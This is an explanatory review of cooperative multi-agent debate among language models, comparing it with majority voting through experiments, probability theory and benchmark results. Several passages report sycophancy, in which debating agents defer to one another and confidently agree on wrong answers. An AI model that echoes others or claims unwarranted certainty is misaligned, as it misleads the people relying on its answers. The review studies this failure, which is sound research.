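# Cooperative multi-agent debate: do language models that discuss their way to agreement give better answers?

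## Two kinds of debate, and the vote they are measured against

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting better answers out of language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several models, called agents and usually copies of the same one, answer a question separately. In each round that follows, every agent reads what the others wrote and may revise its own answer. The rounds continue until the agents agree or reach a fixed limit. Researchers have tried the method on school mathematics, medical diagnosis, computer code and fake news. Interest has grown quickly. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) found 14 studies from 2023 and 70 from 2025, even though its search stopped in July 2025.

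It is much less clear whether the discussion itself helps. A simpler method is to ask one model the same question several times, without any discussion, and take the most common answer. This vote also usually beats a single answer, so a debate is worth the added complexity only if it beats the vote.

### Consensus and competition

The word "debate" covers two different procedures. Competitive debate came first. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two agents argue against each other while a human judge decides who wins. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) published the consensus method that many later studies copy or test, in which the agents revise their answers towards a common one. They cited the 2018 proposal as the closest earlier work, but noted that it differs because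 its agents take turns offering proof and humans assess the debate.

| | Consensus debate | Competitive debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Two or more agents, usually copies of one model | Two agents and a judge |
| What the agents aim for | A common answer, which each reaches by revising its own | Winning the judge's verdict |
| Who decides | The agents, by agreeing or by a vote on their final answers | The judge, a person in the original proposal |
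| What the result is for | A better answer | Supervision of a system whose answers the judge cannot check alone |

The last row matters most. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) also distinguishes debate for oversight from debate for generating answers. The two kinds happen at different times as well. Irving and colleagues designed their contest as a training game, and once training is over the system can state its answer without a debate. Consensus debate doesn't change the model and is run again for every question.

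The literature does not distinguish the two kinds very well. Most papers call the consensus kind "multi-agent debate", or MAD, but Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of the term. Of the 151 distinct designs they counted in the studies they reviewed, 52.3% have the agents settle the answer collectively and 39.1% have a judge settle it. A debate is competitive if the agents argue for opposing answers and only one can win. Having a judge is not enough to make it competitive, since some judges merely merge what cooperating agents have written.

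### Why copies of one model disagree

In 81.5% of the designs in that survey, all the agents in a debate run on the same model.

They do because a model chooses its words partly at random. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw can vary. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities (Xiao and Zhu, 2025, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it favors the most likely tokens. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1, they have about 85% and 15% at temperature 0.5, and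 about 60% and 40% at temperature 2. At temperatures close to zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token.

Each token also depends on the ones before it, so sampling a different token early in a solution can change the rest of it. In practice, some variation remains even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the servers, which process many users' requests in batches. The batch size changes with the load, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum.

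Answers can diverge more when the model writes out its reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the technique with a car park with 3 cars in it, where 2 more arrive. The model writes that there are 3 cars already, that 2 more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5, instead of replying "5" at once. On a longer problem, two runs can take different routes to the same answer, or one can make a mistake at a single step and reach a different answer.

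### Self-consistency, and when a vote helps

Wang and colleagues used this variation in a method called self-consistency. It samples several solutions independently from one model and picks the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Many later papers call it majority voting.

A problem that Du and colleagues used shows how the vote works. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When the download is 40% done, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and the download has to start over. The right answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. Counting only the remaining 120 GB after the restart, an easy mistake, gives 120 minutes. If five sampled solutions end in 160, 120, 160, 100 and 160, the vote returns 160. The method relies on correct solutions reaching the same number while wrong ones reach different numbers.

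With 40 samples per question, the vote raised PaLM-540B's score from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. PaLM-540B was a large Google model of the time. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length, but this did no better than plain counting. It scored 74.1%, because the model assigned its solutions similar probabilities. The method needs answers that can be counted, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It can't be used on biographies without some way to tell whether two of them agree.

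The arithmetic behind the vote is known as the Condorcet jury theorem, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. If a question has two possible answers and each sampled answer is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, then the majority of three votes is right 78.4% of the time. This is the probability that all three are right, 0.7³ = 0.343, plus the probability that exactly two are, 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. With nine votes, the majority is right about 90% of the time, although each individual answer is still right only 70% of the time.

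Voting magnifies a tendency towards wrong answers as well as right ones. If each answer to a two-option question is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three votes is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of nine about 27%. With more than two options, the right answer can have a probability well below half. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that it only has to be the most likely answer for the vote's accuracy to approach 100% as the number of voters grows. On a four-option question, a large enough vote would almost certainly be right if the right answer had a probability of 40% and each of the others 20%.

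Independence is the harder condition to meet, and a test score isn't enough to tell whether a model meets it. A model that scores 70% might have a 70% chance of getting each question right. It could also answer seven questions in ten correctly every time and give the same wrong answer to the other three every time. In the first case, taking the majority of nine votes raises the score to about 90% on two-option questions. In the second, the score stays at 70% however many votes are added, because the copies all make the same errors.

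Real models fall somewhere in between. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, put a number on this with a standard formula: if the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, then n votes are worth only

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, nine votes are worth about three and a half, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than five. With ρ at 1, any number of votes is worth one.

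All this applies to answers that the model produces separately. Once agents read each other's work, their answers are no longer independent. An agent may change its answer because it has found a flaw in its own reasoning, or simply to agree with the others. One concern is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to at the expense of accuracy. Qian describes it as aligning responses with a user's stated views, though in a debate the other party is another agent. One suspected cause is training on human approval, in which people rate a model's replies and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were rather "agreeable" and suggested that this kind of training was perhaps the reason.

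### What counts as equal cost

Three agents that answer independently and then debate for two rounds make nine model calls, three for the first answers and three in each round. Comparing their result with a vote among three answers would be misleading. In the 70% example, going from three votes to nine raises accuracy by nearly 12 points without any discussion, so a debate could show a gain of that size even if the exchange contributed nothing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, made this objection early and compared debates of six and nine responses with votes among the same number. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, also compare their debates with nine votes. They describe these debates as having three rounds because they count the independent first answers as a round.

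A debate uses more tokens than a vote with the same number of calls, because agents in a debate also read each other's answers. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, debates and votes generated about the same amount of text, but the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because every agent processed the others' answers again in each round. The gap is far larger between a debate and a single answer. On one set of hard mathematics problems, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports 252 tokens per question for one answer from a Llama model and 17,809 for a debate.

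Nguyen and colleagues study debates in which one fixed allowance of tokens covers both reading and reasoning. Each additional agent adds a message for the others to read, which leaves them fewer tokens for reasoning. Researchers who compare methods at equal compute therefore have to state whether they match calls or tokens. Matching calls is more favorable to debate.

### The tests

The same few tests come up again and again:

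- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems like the one about Carla's download, each with a single number as its answer.
- MMLU consists of four-option questions from a wide range of academic and professional subjects, so blind guessing scores about 25%.
- GSM-Hard is a harder set of mathematics problems, on which single answers from the Qwen, Ministral and Llama models in *The Cost of Consensus* were right only 20% to 26% of the time.

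Small samples are a recurring weakness. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, but Du and colleagues used 100 of them, as did Ferreira and colleagues. At 80% accuracy, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so a lead of two or three points for either method on a single model could easily be luck. For this reason, Huang and colleagues used the full test set when they repeated the debate experiment.

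Strong models also now make so few mistakes on the easier tests that debate has almost nothing to fix. In 2023, GPT-4 already answered 95.5% of a sample of GSM8K problems correctly in tests by Huang and colleagues. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the effect of debate can be measured only where a model still makes mistakes. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small or older models, and it may not apply to the strongest current models on problems they find hard.

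Researchers disagree about why debate helps. Some think discussion corrects mistakes, because an agent that reads another's reasoning can find the errors in its own. Choi and colleagues argue that almost all of the gain comes from voting, and that a vote on the agents' first independent answers would already provide it. Others think competition made debate useful, because an agent that has to beat an opponent has a reason to look for the opponent's errors, and that the consensus method removed this incentive.

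## The case that discussion corrects mistakes

A vote uses only each agent's final answer. If two agents make the same mistake and a third gets the problem right, the vote goes two to one for the wrong answer, even if the third agent's working shows where the others went wrong. In a discussion, the other two can read that working, find the faulty step in their own, and correct their answers.

Du and colleagues made this case in a 2023 paper from which most consensus debate techniques derive. They compared the process to solving an exam problem in two different ways. You become more confident in the result if both give the same one, and if they don't, you recheck the assumptions behind each until you find the wrong one.

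### The protocol

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Each agent receives the question separately and writes a solution. On GSM8K, the prompt asks it to explain its reasoning and end with a single number.
2. The software pastes the other agents' full solutions into a new prompt for each agent. This prompt asks the agent to use them as additional information and answer the problem again.
3. Each agent writes a new solution, in which it can keep its answer or change it.
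4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 with the latest solutions.

The method needs only the text that the model writes, so it works through a chatbot's public interface. It also needs very little instruction. The mathematics prompts include no instructions to look for errors or defend an answer, and no agent has the role of critic.

Du and colleagues compared a prompt that asked agents to update their responses based on the others' opinions with one that presented those opinions as additional advice. The "advice" wording made the agents more "stubborn", meaning they gave more weight to their own solutions. They took longer to agree, but their final answers were more accurate. This fits the idea that discussion corrects mistakes, because an agent that agrees immediately has not checked anything.

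Later results suggest that neither rewording the prompt nor lengthening the debate reliably improves accuracy. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a prompt that told agents to verify their answers against the others' with one that told them to compare solutions and revise if needed. Final accuracy was 78.2% with the first and 78.1% with the second. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that debates that settled in one round were right about 82% of the time, while longer ones were right only 46% of the time. Agents presumably agree sooner on easy questions, so the longer debates are mostly about hard ones. The finding therefore doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, who varied the prompt on the same kind of problem.

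### Counting gems

The main illustration in the 2023 paper is a problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. That makes 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems.

Two agents answer, and one gets 595. The other treats the number of rubies as unknown, mistakenly applies the "35 fewer" to the emeralds, and tries values until it settles on 40 rubies and a total of 225. A vote between the two answers would tie.

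In the first exchange (round 2 in the paper, where round 1 is the independent answers), the agent that answered 225 accepts that there are 175 − 35 = 140 rubies. It then subtracts 35 again when calculating the emeralds, which gives 245 instead of 280 and a total of 560. The other agent stays at 595. In the second exchange, both answer 595.

The move from 225 to 560 looks like real correction, because the agent redid a subtraction and fixed one of its errors. The agent then changed its answer to 595, but its last message contains no new calculation, only a statement that it agrees with the solution that gave 595. It may have noticed the second error, or it may have just deferred.

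### The results

Du and colleagues ran their main experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with three agents and two rounds. They used 100 GSM8K problems and 100 arithmetic expressions such as 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12. They also had a single agent criticize its own answer and try again, for comparison.

| Method | Arithmetic (% right) | GSM8K (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 77.0 ± 4.2 |
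| One answer, then self-criticism | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 4.3 |
| Vote among three answers | 69.0 ± 4.6 | 81.0 ± 3.9 |
| Debate among three agents | 81.8 ± 2.3 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |

Most of the margins of error match one standard error on 100 questions. On arithmetic, debate beat the vote by nearly 13 points, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. On GSM8K, debate led by 4 points, but the standard error was about 5, so the result doesn't show that debate was better. Debate also did better at choosing chess moves. Over 300 positions, the program Stockfish gave debate's moves an average score of 122.9, against 102.2 for the vote.

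But Huang and colleagues' objection about unequal computation applies here. The vote counted only three answers, while the debates took six model calls if the independent answers count as one of the two rounds, as they do in the paper's illustrations, and nine if they don't.

Part of the arithmetic gain may also have come simply from getting agents to show their working. Agents were told to explain their reasoning on GSM8K problems, but on arithmetic problems they were told only to give an answer at the end of the response. In one of the published arithmetic debates, one agent answers −244 without showing any steps, while the other works through the order of operations and gets the correct answer, −122. After reading this, the first agent writes out the steps too and also gets −122. The discussion corrected the mistake, but an instruction to show the working might have prevented it.

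Du and colleagues also varied the setup:

- On arithmetic, accuracy rose steadily as they added agents. With larger groups the pasted solutions became too long for the model, so ChatGPT summarized them first, and the summaries turned out to improve performance.
- Accuracy also rose with more rounds, up to four. Zhao and colleagues found an earlier plateau with a newer model: 76.5% before any exchange, 78.3% after two rounds and 78.5% after three, with no gain after that.
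- On 20 GSM8K problems, Google's Bard solved 11 alone and ChatGPT solved 14. The two solved 17 when they debated.

Debate also beat a single answer on their tests of factual accuracy.

### When every first answer is wrong

Debate can do more than find the answer that most agents already favor. In some debates run by Du and colleagues, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one. A vote on the first answers can't do this, since it can only return an answer that some agent has given.

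Their clearest example is the problem about Carla's download, which ChatGPT and Bard debated. ChatGPT included the 40 minutes before the restart but counted only the remaining 120 GB after it, and answered 120 minutes. Bard worked out that the whole file takes 100 minutes and noted that the download has to start again, but still subtracted the part already downloaded. It also left out the first 40 minutes, and answered 100 minutes. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT correctly answered 160 minutes.

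Each wrong solution included a figure that the other lacked. ChatGPT's had the 40 minutes that Bard's left out, and Bard's had the 100 minutes for a full download. Voting discards these correct parts. If agents regularly combine them, discussion can produce correct answers that voting on the same solutions can't.

The paper reports "many cases" of this kind but doesn't give a rate. These corrections may also have happened simply because the agents got another try. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in ten. Three independent attempts will all fail about 73% of the time, and the next attempt will still succeed 10% of the time. Some debates that start with every agent wrong would therefore end with the right answer even if the agents ignored each other.

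Zhao and colleagues measured how often debate reaches the right answer when every copy of a model starts with a wrong one. They had four copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, debate for five rounds on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. All four first answers were wrong on about 17% of the questions. The debate reached the right answer on 9.9% of those, or roughly 1.7 of every 100 questions overall. The effect is small, and it includes any questions that a second attempt without debate would have solved.

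In the same experiment, the rest of the gain came from questions where at least one agent started with the right answer but the vote missed it. These made up about 7% of the questions, and debate corrected about half of them, or roughly 4 in every 100 questions overall. Debate also changed 5% of the vote's right answers to wrong ones, which offset most of that gain. Accuracy rose from 75.7% for the vote on the first answers to 77.9% for the debate. (These are averages over the five test sets, so the parts don't add up exactly.) Most of the corrections therefore spread an answer that an agent already had.

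The theory also doesn't cover cases where every agent starts out wrong. Hu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, debate can beat a vote on the agents' first answers. According to the summary in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), a central condition is that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth.

### Later evidence that agents use each other's reasoning

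Discussion can correct mistakes only if agents respond to the quality of an argument as well as to its final answer. To test whether they do, Zhao and colleagues took pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier debates, removed every mention of the answer so that an agent could not copy it, and matched each pair in length. They then showed the solutions to an agent and measured how likely it was to give each answer. In all four combinations of model and test set, the agent was more likely to give the right answer after reading correct reasoning than after reading incorrect reasoning.

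The largest gains come from logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had agents work out which characters were knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, or spies, who may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time and could revise their view of each after discussing it. On puzzles with four characters, the average agent's accuracy rose from 35.3% before the debate to 77.1% after it. With eight characters, it rose from 22.7% to 44.9%.

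Gains that large are unlikely to be noise, and they suggest that discussion helps most when a solution consists of separate steps that others can check. But they don't show how much of the improvement came from reading what other agents wrote, because going through the characters one by one also gives each agent more chances to think. Four of Wu and colleagues' six teams also combined different models, so the results are weaker evidence about copies of one model.

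Some models were also much better than others at correcting a mistake that the majority shared. When Gemini 2.5 Flash started in a wrong majority, it ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time. In one team, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. These corrections were rare, but of all the changes Wu and colleagues tracked, they had the strongest positive link with final accuracy.

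A defender of discussion can also argue that standard debate contains too little of it. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, point out that every agent sees the others' solutions but no agent has to examine a particular one. They added a step before each revision in which every agent advises each of the others on that agent's current solution. The advice can support the reasoning, point out an error or ask a question, and the recipient can ignore it. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the average agent's accuracy was 29.8% with standard debate and 35.4% with the advice step. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 54.1% to 58.0%.

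The advice takes a lot of compute, since four agents send 12 messages of advice in each exchange on top of their four revised solutions. Bao and colleagues report that further experiments controlling for the number of calls also supported the method. If that holds up, some of the disappointing results for debate come from a protocol in which agents mostly just look at each other's answers.

### Debates that end wrong

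Du and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses besides the amount of computation debate requires. In long debates, the models tended to focus on the most recent messages and lose track of earlier ones. The "agreeable" agents also sometimes converged on a wrong answer, then confidently affirmed that it was correct and that they all agreed on it. Du and colleagues blamed this partly on the models' inability to express uncertainty properly.

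Two of the published failed debates show how this happens. In one problem, a concertgoer estimates the audience at 48, which is 20% too high. One agent starts with the right answer, 48 / 1.2 = 40. The other takes 20% off 48 and gets 38.4. In the first exchange, the agent with the right answer objects to the other's reasoning, but then takes 20% off 48 too. Both finish at 38, after rounding to a whole number of people.

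The other problem is to find how many toys an hour a worker makes. The agents begin with 22 and 2, both wrong. In the first exchange, one of them reaches 18, so discussion has produced a right answer from two wrong ones. The other sets up the same equation but makes a slip and gets 7. In the second exchange, the agent that had 7 changes its answer to 3.6, and the agent that had 18 agrees with it, so both are wrong again.

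Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how often debating agents all end up wrong together. Each debate used three copies of one model, as in Du and colleagues' work, and was compared with agents that reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing each other's. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers for two of the three models tested. But the debating agents all ended up wrong together more often than the agents that worked alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model.

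### How the method spread

Even so, the approach caught on quickly, because researchers can apply it to almost any question by changing a few lines of a prompt. General reasoning and mathematics are the most common subjects in the 141 studies that Motger and colleagues reviewed, because answers in those areas are easy to check. In medicine, software and security, researchers mostly add debate to make an existing system more reliable.

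The usual design is still close to the original, with agents that run on copies of one model. In 72.2% of designs, all the agents read each other's messages, and in 86.1% they receive the messages word for word. In 94.7%, they have access only to the current debate. Some successors changed parts of the design. ReConcile, for example, gives more weight in the final vote to agents that report more confidence.

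Of the 97 designs with a defined method for settling the final answer, 46.4% still take a majority vote after the discussion, and only 20.6% continue until the agents all agree or reach a limit on rounds. Motger and colleagues concluded that researchers had adopted the standard pattern by convention, and that few had compared it with the alternatives.

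## The case that voting does the work

A debate that ends in a vote could improve on a single answer by collecting several answers or by letting the agents read each other's work, so it is hard to tell what the discussion added. Choi and colleagues separated the two effects by counting the agents' votes before any discussion and again after it. On most of their tests, the vote before discussion did about as well as the one after, or better. To explain this, they proposed a theory in which reading other agents' answers neither helps nor hurts on average.

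### Beliefs as counts

The theory covers one question with K possible answers. Each agent has a belief vector, which is a list of K positive numbers, one for each answer. The agent produces its answer in two steps:

1. It draws a set of K probabilities that add up to 1. The draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random probabilities from such a list. An answer with a larger number tends to get a larger probability.
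2. It draws its answer according to those probabilities.

The first step represents the model's uncertainty about the question, and the second represents the randomness of sampling. Averaged over both, the chance that an agent gives a particular answer is that answer's number divided by the sum of all the numbers. If there are two possible answers and the right one comes first, an agent with the belief (4, 1) has an 80% chance of being right.

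The beliefs (4, 1) and (40, 10) both mean 80%, but the second has ten times the weight, so new evidence changes it much less.

### The voting theorem

The first theorem is about agents that start with the same belief and answer independently. Let N be the number of agents, and let Δ be the right answer's lead, meaning its average probability minus that of the most likely wrong answer. If N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is right with a probability of at least

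1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

This approaches 1 as N grows, but getting close takes many agents. In the earlier four-option example, with the right answer at 40% and the others at 20% each, Δ is 0.2, so the theorem doesn't apply until there are more than 100 agents. With 1,000 agents, it guarantees a probability of about 99%.

Choi and colleagues also give a simpler bound for agents that are each right with a probability p above one half:

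1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

For five agents that are each right 80% of the time, this bound guarantees only 59% accuracy for the majority vote, but an exact calculation gives 94.2%. The bounds are useful for showing that large votes work, but they are too loose to be informative for the three to seven agents typical of debates. For groups that small, it is better to calculate the probability directly.

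### Why an exchange changes nothing on average

In each round, an agent tallies its own answer and those of the agents it reads, then adds the counts to its belief vector. This is the correct Bayesian update if every answer is an independent draw from the same unknown probabilities. The process closely resembles Pólya's urn, in which you draw a colored ball and put it back along with another of the same color.

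Suppose five copies of a model all have the belief (4, 1) and all read each other. On average, four of them give the right answer. Adding four right answers and one wrong one gives (8, 2), which is still 80%. The actual number varies by chance:

| Right answers out of five | Probability | New belief | New chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | (9, 1) | 90% |
| 4 | 41.0% | (8, 2) | 80% |
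| 3 | 20.5% | (7, 3) | 70% |
| 2 | 5.1% | (6, 4) | 60% |
| 1 | 0.6% | (5, 5) | 50% |
| 0 | 0.03% | (4, 6) | 40% |

If you weight the last column by the probabilities, the average is exactly 80%.

The second theorem generalizes this. Let p be an agent's belief in the right answer, A the total of its belief vector, and n the number of answers it reads. If the agents it reads also have an average belief of p, it should expect np right answers among them. Its expected new belief is then

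(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p

Mathematicians call a sequence like this, whose expected next value is always its current one, a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which can rise or fall a long way by luck but on average stays the same.

The theorem requires that the average belief of the agents being read equal the reader's own. This holds when identical copies all read each other, because they all add the same counts. It also holds for an agent that reads only its own previous answer, so the theory implies that a model gains nothing on average from rereading its own work.

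The condition can fail when agents read only some of the others. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, three agents stand in a line and read only themselves and their immediate neighbors. All start with the belief (1, 1), and only the agent at one end answers correctly. Belief in the right answer becomes 50% for that agent, 40% for the middle agent and 25% for the agent at the far end. The middle agent reads all three, and their average is 38.3%, so its belief will fall slightly in the next round, on average. If the agent at the first end had been the only one to answer incorrectly, the middle agent's belief would rise by the same amount, on average. When the condition fails, beliefs can therefore trend toward or away from the right answer.

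### What a group loses by agreeing

Debate could make a vote less accurate even if the agents' average accuracy stays the same, because voting also depends on the agents making different mistakes, and debate may lead them to make the same ones.

Five independent agents that are each right 80% of the time reach the right answer by majority vote 94.2% of the time. If they copy each other until all five give the same answer, and each is still right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 80% of the time, because the five answers amount to one vote. Copying therefore lowers the group's accuracy by 14 points without making any agent less accurate on average.

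The loss in the counting model is smaller, because agents keep some of their original belief. When agents start from (4, 1), a vote taken after one exchange is right 92.0% of the time. When they start from (0.4, 0.1), which is the same 80% with a tenth of the weight, the vote is right 88.0% of the time. Agents that give less weight to their own first view come closer to copying.

Real agents often end up unanimous. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents decided which of two responses was better. At first, the number of correct agents varied widely from question to question. By the second round, the agents in most groups were either all correct or all wrong.

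Losing independence can also help. If each agent has only a 40% chance of being right on a two-option question, a majority vote of five independent agents is right 31.7% of the time. If all five instead copy one member chosen at random, the group is right 40% of the time. So debate can beat the vote on hard questions even if no agent notices a mistake. A gain on questions that the majority gets wrong does not by itself show that discussion corrects errors.

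### Does average accuracy stay flat?

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of the five agents over five rounds, without taking a vote. They describe the results as essentially flat, which fits only some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its average accuracy went from 79.0% to 78.7% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, but fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 40.5% on the formal logic questions in MMLU.

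A bigger problem is that these figures begin after the first exchange. Before any exchange, single answers from the same model were right 87.1% of the time on GSM8K and 81.4% of the time on a set of arithmetic problems. After one exchange, the averages were 77.4% and 54.0%. The theory predicts no change on average, and these drops of about 10 and 27 points are much too large to fit that prediction. On the other five tests, which are multiple-choice, the first exchange changed average accuracy by less than two points.

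Part of the drop may come from errors in the software that extracts each agent's final answer. Choi and colleagues warn that such errors sometimes occur, and they may be more common with numerical answers than with multiple-choice letters. If the drop is real, it supports voting more strongly than the theory does, because exchanging answers did harm rather than having no effect.

They also ran a more direct test on the formal logic questions. They took a debate at a given round, ran the next round five times from that point, and compared the average accuracy with the starting accuracy. In six such comparisons, three for each of two models, the change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.3. This test is closer to the theorem's claim, which is about the expected result of the next round given the current one. However, it covers only one subject, and only debates in which each agent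 read some but not all of the others.

Even if average accuracy stayed perfectly flat, that would be weak evidence that agents merely count answers. The theorem applies to each question separately, while the figures are averages over a whole test. The average would also be flat if discussion raised accuracy by 10 points on half the questions and lowered it by 10 points on the rest.

### Tilting the updates towards right answers

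According to the theory, debate can improve average accuracy only if something makes right answers more influential than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with Qwen2.5-7B:

- In the oracle variant, the software locks an agent's answer as soon as it is right.
- In the conformist variant, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round.
- In the follower variant, an agent has a 30% chance of adopting the previous round's majority answer. Otherwise it revises its answer as usual.

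The oracle variant helped the most, averaging 82.9% over the seven tests after five rounds, against 70.8% for ordinary debate. It needs the answer key, so it can only be used on questions whose answers are already known. Choi and colleagues present it as an upper bound on what such a tilt could achieve. But some of the gain doesn't come from debate, because an agent that stops at its first right answer is more likely to reach one with each extra attempt, even if it never reads the other agents' work.

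The other two variants need no answer key. Both raised the average accuracy of two-round debates from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still below the 76.9% from a plain vote on the first answers. About three quarters of the follower variant's gain came from arithmetic, where accuracy rose from 76% to 92%. The first exchange had also lowered accuracy most in arithmetic, so the variant seems mainly to have limited that loss.

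It makes sense that these variants came close to the vote without beating it, because the more consistently agents follow the majority, the more often their debate ends in the answer a vote would have produced.

### Counting answers and weighing arguments

The main weakness of the theory is that its agents never consider arguments, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess count equally. People who think discussion corrects mistakes believe that agents can tell the two apart at least some of the time. The theory assumes they can't, so its conclusion that arguing doesn't help is unsurprising.

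Counting answers can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found that correct reasoning helped agents more than incorrect reasoning even with the answers removed. Counting might still be a good approximation if this effect is small, or if agents usually defer to the majority anyway.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep the counting model but have agents state their confidence from 0 to 10, and weight each answer accordingly. They prove that if more confident answers are more often right, belief in the right answer rises on average. For example, if right answers count fully and wrong ones count half, five agents that start from (4, 1) have an expected belief of about 84% after one exchange, instead of 80%.

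This works only if a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and language models tend to be overconfident. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two small models to state their confidence more accurately and to use other agents' confidence. Debates between the trained agents beat a plain vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, mostly by less than two points. The training also rewarded right answers directly, so better use of confidence may not explain all of the gain.

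Their other proposal is to start with more varied answers by sampling ten and keeping the five that differ most. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91%. In the counting model, however, the method could lower the share of right answers. If eight of the ten answers are right and the two wrong ones differ from each other, it keeps both wrong answers and only three right ones, so the share falls from 80% to 60%. The proof that variety is beneficial excludes such cases by assuming that having more distinct answers never makes the right outcome less likely.

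*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) comes closer to supplying the missing ingredient by adding a "private critique" to the update, which is the agent's own assessment of what it has read. Belief in the right answer rises on average if the critique favors that answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does. The theorem assumes that training produces such critiques, so experiments have to establish whether agents can make them.

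### A theory in which debate finds the truth

Hu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Choi and colleagues, also by treating agents as Bayesian. In their theory, agents try to work out the right way to understand a question, which they call its latent concept. An agent judges each possible concept by how well it explains the question and everything the other agents have written:

P(concept | question, responses) ∝ P(concept) × P(question | concept) × P(response 1 | concept) × P(response 2 | concept) × …

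One good response can therefore outweigh several bad ones. Suppose an agent has read the question and considers two concepts equally likely, one right and one wrong. It then reads three responses. Two are each twice as likely under the wrong concept, and the third is ten times as likely under the right one. The odds are then 10 to 4 in favor of the right concept, a probability of about 71%. If each response gave the answer suggested by the concept that made it more likely, a vote would have gone two to one for the wrong answer.

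Hu and colleagues claim to prove that debate is more accurate than a vote on the first answers. The proof assumes that at least one first response fits the true concept best, and that the agents' responses are independent given the concept. They acknowledge that independence may not hold if agents copy or refer to each other, which agents in a debate are asked to do.

Even with these assumptions, the proof fails because it requires average accuracy to rise in every round in which at least one response fits the true concept. If the third response in the example were only twice as likely under the true concept, the odds for that concept would be 2 to 4, and belief in it would fall from 50% to 33%.

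The comparison with voting has a separate flaw. The proof treats the first vote as about as accurate as the average agent, with a small difference that disappears in large groups. But if agents are independently right 80% of the time, the vote is 14 points more accurate than the average agent with five agents, and the gap approaches 20 points as the group grows. The proof leaves out this gap, which is the whole benefit of voting. At most, the argument describes conditions under which discussion could make the average agent more accurate. It doesn't show that discussion would improve accuracy more than a vote already does.

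### An attempt to reconcile the two

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* argues that each theory is right about a different situation. Debate neither helps nor hurts when identical agents all read each other, but it corrects mistakes when something breaks the symmetry, such as a response clearly better than the rest. In the simplest case, at least one agent has the right answer.

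The two theories differ over whether agents who read a right answer add one to a count or recognize that it explains the question better. They don't differ over whether a right answer is there to be read, since both can describe the same debate with the same first answers. In the counting model, at least one of five independent agents with the belief (4, 1) gives the right answer 99.97% of the time, yet their average belief doesn't rise.

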